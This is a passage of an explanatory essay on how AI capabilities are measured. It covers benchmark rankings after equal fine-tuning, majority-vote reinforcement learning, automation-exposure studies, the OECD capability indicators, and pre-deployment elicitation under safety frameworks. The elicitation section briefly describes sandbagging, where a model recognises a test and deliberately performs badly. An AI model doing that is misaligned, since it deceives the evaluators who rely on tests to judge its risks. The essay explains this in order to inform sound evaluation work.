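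The small models apparently knew enough to beat guessing but couldn't handle the multiple-choice format. Some choose option A far too often. Other researchers had attributed emergence to scoring answers as simply right or wrong, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found the jump on MMLU when they used a measure that gives credit for putting some probability on the right answer.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tries to turn this effect into a forecasting method. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA models from different stages of their general training and varied the amount of data for the smallest size. They wanted to use the effect of fine-tuning on models that still fail a task to predict when larger models will succeed at it given a few solved examples. If such forecasts are reliable, an expert could use them, along with the failures of current models, to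 estimate what the next generation will do.

### Do different benchmarks then agree?

If equal training removes the effect of uneven practice, different benchmarks should rank models more similarly after it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this on 61 models of up to 14 billion weights, using 24 benchmarks on subjects from grammar to medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 adapted models.

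They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree about two pairs and disagree about one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

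Average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, without training, raised tau only to 0.61.

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks before training probably reflects useful differences in models' strengths, which equal training would hide. A model whose developer concentrated on medicine should do unusually well on medical questions, and a hospital would want to know that. But the agreement between GSM8K and MathQA was only 0.55 before training, compared with 0.84 after it. Both test mathematical word problems, so it is hard to see why different strengths would make their results differ so much.

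A more serious limitation is that much of the agreement comes from including models of very different sizes. Zhang and colleagues also compared models of similar size:

| Weights | Tau as released | Tau after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
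| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training helps in every group, but the insurer may well be choosing between models that fit on the same computer. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ranking on one benchmark would be a weak guide to which model will handle the insurer's letters best.

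The researchers also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. This is reasonable for a first experiment, but it means the results apply to tasks where this kind of training usually works.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to create the increased agreement artificially. Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific abstracts. This ranking agreed with the fine-tuned benchmark rankings at 0.78.

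### Training on the questions without the answers

Many benchmarks don't come with a training set. The AIME mathematics competitions have no official one, and most of the practice questions supplied with MMLU test reading comprehension rather than knowledge. Testers then have to find training data elsewhere, and the data they choose can distort the result.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The choice of dataset probably matters more for reasoning tasks, because the examples contain long worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. A model trained on them learns a way of working through problems as well as the form of the answer,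 and a way of working that suits one model may not suit another. Training every model on the same dataset would then favour some of them.

Wang and Heckel train models without worked solutions, using reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test requires. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing their answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and makes the model more likely to give it.

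Training a model to always give its most common answer can raise its score even though nobody supplies the correct answers. Suppose a model answers each of three questions correctly in 60% of its attempts. On a fourth, it is right in 30% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 50%. Its average score is 52.5%. After the training, it gets the first three questions right every time and the fourth wrong every time, so its score rises to 75%.

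For a range of open models, the correlation between the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after the models had the same preparation. Changing the single practice question moved the score on MATH500 by less than 1 point. Models that practised on half of MATH500 did almost as well on the other half, so the gains don't come from fitting the particular questions.

Some teams that had fine-tuned models for mathematical reasoning reported an average lead of 27 points over the base model with 7 billion weights. That lead almost disappeared when Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same two-stage training. They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

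The conclusion is plausible, because a majority vote can only strengthen answers that a model already gives. But the 27 points came from the teams' own papers, so different test conditions may explain part of the change. A model that is right more consistently is also more useful to anyone who asks a question only once. And DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept its lead.

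The method also raised scores on a test of diagnosis from patient records, from 21.9% to 42.3% for Gemma-3-1B and from 69.4% to 86% for MedGemma-3-4B. Two Qwen3 models did about as well as human doctors, although the models received all the findings at once and didn't have to decide which tests to order.

Both stages are necessary on unfamiliar tasks. Without the single solved example, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because a model can always make its answers agree by giving the same one every time. The method also doesn't suit programming, where correct programs can look quite different from one another, so a vote among them isn't very informative.

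This method might suit PIAAC, which has no training set and mostly short answers. Wang and Heckel used it on a set of 60 AIME questions, about as many as in PIAAC's numeracy test. The OECD could run an open model on its own computers to keep the questions private. But Wang and Heckel tested only text, and nobody knows how well the method would work on photographs and graphs.

### Objections to equal training

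Most people use models as they are released. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form benefits from whatever practice its developer gave it, and doesn't care whether a rival could have done better with the same training. For this person, the score after equal training describes a model they can't use. Zhang and colleagues accept this and present their method as an addition to ordinary testing. Their argument is strongest for base models, which hardly anyone uses without adapting them first.

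Equal training is also impossible if a company won't let outsiders train its model. Zhang and colleagues respond that this is the company's fault, and that a ranking of this kind would give companies a reason to allow it. Perhaps it would, but a tester who needs to compare the leading commercial models this year can't wait for that. All the experiments above used models with public weights, most of them small.

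The problem can also affect specialised models. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) set out to compare leading pre-trained forecasting models with their fine-tuned versions. Of the top five models on the leaderboard it used, only two were both available for fine-tuning and free of leaked test data.

Leaked data would be a problem even for models that anyone can train, because giving them all the same training makes up for differences in earlier training on the task but doesn't remove memorized answers. The base model that reproduced HumanEval problems in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could probably still reproduce many of them after training on other programming exercises.

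The cost of preparing models is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 hours on H100 processors fine-tuning all 56 models, 25 times as long as testing them. At USD 3 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost a little over USD 500 per model. On GSM8K, Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes to test a small model as released, about two hours with their own method and more than ten hours with ordinary fine-tuning.

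The objection that the result depends on the training is harder to answer. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned different base models on the same data and measured how many points each gained for every tenfold increase in the number of examples. Models can differ in this rate as well as in their starting score, so the winner may depend on when the training stops. Here are two invented models, one gaining 4 points per tenfold increase and the other 8:

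| Training examples | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 62% | 66% |

A tester who reports only the last row would mislead an insurer with 1,000 old letters to train on. Publishing the scores at several training set sizes would be better.

The kind of practice matters too. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned models to choose between given options and found that they improved on the types of task in the training data, but little on others. One model with 0.6 billion weights raised its score from 22.2% to 60.5% at sorting bank customers' queries into categories, largely because it learned to answer in the right format. A larger model that could already answer in that format had less to gain from the same training.

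### Which score to use

The right score depends on the decision:

| Decision | Most useful score |
|---|---|
| Which model to use as it comes | Score as released, on tasks like the user's own |
| Which model to fine-tune | Score after equal training, with about as much data as the user has |
| Whether a developer has found a more efficient way to train models | Score after equal training, for models with the same computation |
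| Whether AI could pass a test within a budget | The best score that any affordable preparation can produce |

LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard that ranks models after the same training, is meant for choosing a model to fine-tune. It likens the top model on an ordinary leaderboard to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. That is a fair warning for someone about to fine-tune a model, but a user who needs answers right away may sensibly prefer the model that is already prepared.

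The last decision is the OECD's, and it doesn't require equal treatment at all. If *S*(*m*, *p*) is the score of model *m* after preparation *p*, the OECD wants to know:

> max *S*(*m*, *p*), over all models *m* and all preparations *p* that cost at most *B* and take at most time *M*

A team trying to pass PIAAC would pick the most promising model, choose data to suit it and try several kinds of training. *No Second Run* does something similar on a small scale. It tests each base model under several procedures and keeps the best score, since any single procedure may underestimate what a model can do. An experiment that gives every model the same training therefore sets only a minimum for the OECD's answer. If the best model scores 83%, a team that prepared one model as well as it could might get a higher score.

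## How do other assessments define what AI can do now?

Labour economists and AI companies also publish findings about what AI can currently do, but few of them use the OECD's limit of USD 1 million and one year for preparing a system. Some count a task as within AI's abilities however much work is still needed to prepare a system for it, and others count only what systems can do without further work. They can therefore disagree about whether AI can do a task even if they agree about the technology.

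An invented office task shows how assessments can differ on whether AI can do something now. A clerk at a wholesaler receives 2,000 scanned invoices a month from 300 suppliers, each with its own layout. She spends two minutes per invoice copying the supplier's name, the date and the amount due into the accounting system. A released model with a simple instruction gets all three details right on 88% of the invoices. Two engineers then spend a month fine-tuning it on old invoices and writing a program that checks its answers against the company's records, which raises the figure to 97%. The wholesaler would let a system work unattended if it got all three details right on 95% of the invoices.

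### Any task, given enough data

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) uses the most generous definition. It estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. It covered 702 occupations, using a US government database of the tasks and abilities each one involves.

Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if people could specify its tasks well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them, "conditional on the availability of big data", and a 0 otherwise. The rule was strict in that a single task that couldn't be automated was enough for a 0. But it assumed the data was available, though getting data is often the most expensive part of a project, and it set no limit on money or time.

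They also allowed for simplifying the work. Builders do this when they assemble parts of a house in a factory, where a robot doesn't have to cope with mud and weather. The wholesaler could do it by making all 300 suppliers use the same form. The OECD's experts, by contrast, could change the format of a PIAAC question only to remove trivial obstacles.

Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, computers could already perform almost any task that avoided three "engineering bottlenecks". These were perceiving and handling objects in complex surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence. To rate the other 632 occupations, they took nine measures of how much each job depends on these abilities, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A program learned from the 70 labelled jobs how the measures related to the labels. It then gave every occupation a number *f*,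 with similar numbers for similar jobs, and converted it into a probability:

> *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 2 gives 88%. Jobs above 70% counted as high risk.

The researchers tested the program 100 times by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the rest. Given one job labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. If the group had been too optimistic about all clerical work, the program would have reproduced that error.

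The program could also contradict its training labels. The people who trained it had labelled waiters 0, but it gave waiters a 94% probability of automation, which put them in the high-risk group. Frey and Osborne expected the program to correct labelling mistakes in this way. Here I would trust the label more, because the people had read a description of the job and the program used only nine numbers.

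The 47% is also partly a forecast. The labels concerned equipment that was state of the art in 2013, but Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as ones that computers might take over in "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many would actually disappear.

Data entry keyers, whose work is close to the invoice task, got a label of 1 and a probability of 99%, and billing clerks got a probability of 96%. By this definition, AI could read the invoices in 2013, even if no one had collected the examples to train it.

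### What a language model does alone, and with added software

Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) separated what a language model could do by itself from what it could do with software that someone might build around it. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper called a task "exposed" if access to the technology would cut a worker's time on it by at least half without lowering the quality. This standard is much easier to meet than full automation, because the worker can do the rest of the task and correct the model's mistakes.

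Raters imagined OpenAI's most powerful text model, with a limit of 2,000 words of input and no knowledge of the past year's events. They gave each task one of four labels:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| E0 | The model alone doesn't halve the time at equal quality, and neither of the additions below would help enough |
| E1 | The model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, at least halves the time |
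| E2 | The model alone may not, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would |
| E3 | The model would save significant time if the worker also had a system that can view, caption and create images |

For the analysis, the researchers merged E3 into E2. They set no budget for the imagined software, and their examples allowed raters to assume a lot. For instance, negotiating a contract counts as E2 because each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the dispute. The researchers acknowledge in the instructions that many people would first have to accept the new tool.

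Eloundou and colleagues then added up the labels in three ways. They used human raters, including people who had reviewed model answers for OpenAI, and also had GPT-4 rate the tasks:

| Measure | What counts as exposed | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 15% | 14% |
| Beta | E1, plus half of E2 | 31% | 35% |
| Zeta | E1 and E2 | 47% | 56% |

Added software tripled the share of exposed tasks according to the human raters and quadrupled it according to GPT-4. The share of American workers with at least half of their tasks exposed rose even more, from about 3% with the model alone to up to 49% with software and image tools. For example, an occupation with 20 tasks, three of them E1 and eight E2, would go from 15% exposed to 55%, passing the 50% threshold.

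Most of the exposure depended on products that companies had yet to develop or put into wide use. Beta gives tasks that need such products half weight to allow for the extra investment. The half is a convention, and it stays the same whether the product would take a weekend of programming or a hundred engineers.

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed only a little more often than chance on what the model could do alone. They gave the same answer about E1 for 80.8% of tasks, but because each put only about 15% of tasks in that group, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. These figures imply that GPT-4 labelled as E1 only about a third of the tasks that people did. On zeta, the two agreed on 82.1% of tasks, compared with about 50% by chance. Apparently, it was fairly clear whether language models were relevant to a task, but much less clear whether a worker would need extra software.

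The invoice task is E3 because the instructions list reading text from PDFs and scanning images under that label. It counts as 0 in alpha, 0.5 in beta and 1 in zeta. The researchers left images out of E1 even though GPT-4 could already interpret them. Chatbots now accept scans directly, so the same rule would make the task E1 if the clerk could check the model's answers in under a minute per invoice. At 88%, the released model could meet that standard, although the wholesaler wouldn't let it work unattended.

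### The OECD drops the hypothetical project

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released on 3 June 2025, rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, vision, social interaction and handling objects. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI has solved, to level 5, for performance that matches every aspect of the human ability.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* rates AI at the highest level at which it shows "robust and reliable" performance. The experts judged capabilities that researchers had demonstrated in the literature, using formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems. They still relied on their own judgement where good tests didn't exist, especially for creativity and social interaction, but they no longer estimated what a team could build with a given budget.

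They finalised the ratings in November 2024. AI performed between levels 2 and 3 across the scales, according to the OECD's summary. Models such as GPT-4o reached level 3 in language. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* explains that they fell short of level 4 partly because they made things up and had little ability to keep learning.

The OECD planned its first update of the ratings for early 2026, but in June its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new ones. The published ratings are now two years old, and current models would probably score higher on some of the scales.

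With the new method, anyone can compare a rating with the studies behind it, and the experts don't have to agree on what USD 1 million would buy or whether to count a technique that appears halfway through the year. The indicators also cover physical and social abilities that PIAAC leaves out.

But they don't completely resolve the argument about narrow and general systems. A rating describes the state of the art across the field, which includes robots and single-purpose programs as well as language models. The OECD notes that a particular system may fall below the rated level in some abilities, and that narrow abilities can be hard to combine.

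With its new method, the OECD can no longer compare AI directly with adults, because a five-level scale made of descriptions can't show how many workers score no higher than AI. The method may also underrate AI in areas where researchers have shown little interest. Because it relies on published results, a lack of research, like the one the PIAAC experts saw in numeracy, could easily look like a technical limit.

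The OECD planned to forecast AI progress by having experts study research plans for likely breakthroughs and answer monthly surveys. Separating forecasts from ratings of current AI seems sensible, since the PIAAC experts had often mixed the two. But an ordinary engineering project that uses known methods fits neither category. The wholesaler's two engineers, for example, don't need a breakthrough, but nobody will have demonstrated their system before they build it.

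*The OECD AI exposure measure* (May 2026) uses the indicators to compare AI's capabilities in the nine areas with what each occupation requires. It combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index, where a smaller gap means that the job is more exposed. As a simplified example, suppose AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction. A job that needs exactly those levels has no gap, while a job that needs level 4 in both has a gap of 1 in language and 2 in social interaction.

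The gaps were smallest in routine information processing and administrative work, and largest in jobs that require judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. The measure is meant to help governments look 5 to 10 years ahead, but Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD does not present it as a prediction of job losses. Even where the gap is small, someone still has to build the product and persuade an employer to use it.

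The indicators rate abilities and the exposure measure rates whole occupations, so neither directly shows whether AI can handle the invoices. Someone would first have to decide what levels of vision and language the invoices require. The clerk's job probably has a small gap, but that would not establish that AI can do this particular task reliably. The engineers' 97% would not count as evidence until someone published it.

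### Why safety evaluators prepare a model before testing it

AI companies test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. A company that wrongly concludes a model can't do these things may release it with too few safeguards, and users may then discover abilities the testers missed. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, a practice called *elicitation*. They may improve the instructions, give the model tools and more computing time, or train it further.

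OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its rules for dangerous capabilities, already gave this reason for considering fine-tuning and tailored prompts. Such preparation also helps with refusals, because a model that has learned to decline dangerous questions can score zero on questions it knows how to answer. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

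A model's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That higher figure is more relevant if someone misusing the model can easily tell which attempt worked. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers and lists results based on five attempts as an example of elicitation.

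Unlike the OECD's experts, safety evaluators actually prepare the AI for the test and measure the result. But they can't try every method, and someone may find a better one after the model's release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI started rewriting that framework again in 2026.

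The resulting claims often describe a model together with its tools. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This meant Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, provided it had "the right tools and access".

#### What the EU's Code requires

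The most explicit requirements for preparation are in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The chapter applies to models that could pose risks across society. Companies can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, or show that they comply by other means. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

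A company that signs the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. It must at least match two things:

- what the people who might misuse the model could draw out of it
- the tools and other software that the model is likely to have in ordinary use

Fine-tuning appears in the Code as an example of a suitable method, alongside better prompts, tools and more computing time.

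The Code sets no fixed budget, but it requires that evaluators have enough time, computing power, staff and engineering support, and suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas the OECD set a maximum of one year.

The Code does give a budget in its rules on computer security, which describe a typical non-state attacker as a group with the skills of about ten experienced professionals, several months to work and up to EUR 1 million to spend. This is close to the OECD's imagined project. The Code doesn't apply this figure to elicitation, so evaluators have to decide for themselves what a misuser could afford.

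#### What Anthropic requires of itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, leaves more to the company's judgement. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with the results of its capability evaluations. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but the rules for these reports set no minimum amount of prompting, tools or fine-tuning. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

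Some of the thresholds imply a lot of preparation. One concerns what a well-resourced team could do with a model's help in developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A test that gave the model only a simple prompt would be weak evidence of what such a team could achieve.

Another threshold is for automating AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This limits what the system may cost compared with the people it replaces, whereas the OECD limited what a team could spend on building a system.

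The Code gives outsiders a clearer standard than Anthropic's policy for judging whether a company did enough to prepare its model before testing, though "state of the art" will mean something different next year. Under Anthropic's policy, readers have to judge the effort from each Risk Report. Readers can't assume under either document that two companies prepared their models equally.

### The same invoices under each definition

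The table starts with the definitions that allow for the most development that hasn't been done yet. No safety framework covers reading invoices, but the table treats it as if it were a dangerous capability. The answers for Frey and Osborne and for Eloundou and colleagues follow their rules as originally written.

| Definition | Work that nobody has done yet | Limit on preparation | Can AI read the invoices? |
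|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Collecting data, building the system, simplifying the task | None | Yes |
| Eloundou and colleagues, with added software (zeta) | Any software that is easy to imagine, plus image tools | None | Yes, as help for the clerk |
| OECD, PIAAC studies | Adapting known techniques | USD 1 million and one year in the original version | Yes, because two engineers can do it in a month |
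| EU Code | None, because evaluators prepare the model before testing it | No maximum; at least 20 business days for most evaluations | Yes, at 97% or better |
| Anthropic's policy | None, but the thresholds refer to what well-resourced users could do | No fixed amount | Probably yes, if the evaluators go as far as the engineers did |
| OECD indicators | None | Only performance already demonstrated | No direct answer, because they rate abilities |
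| Eloundou and colleagues, model alone (alpha) | None | An ordinary chat interface, text only | No |
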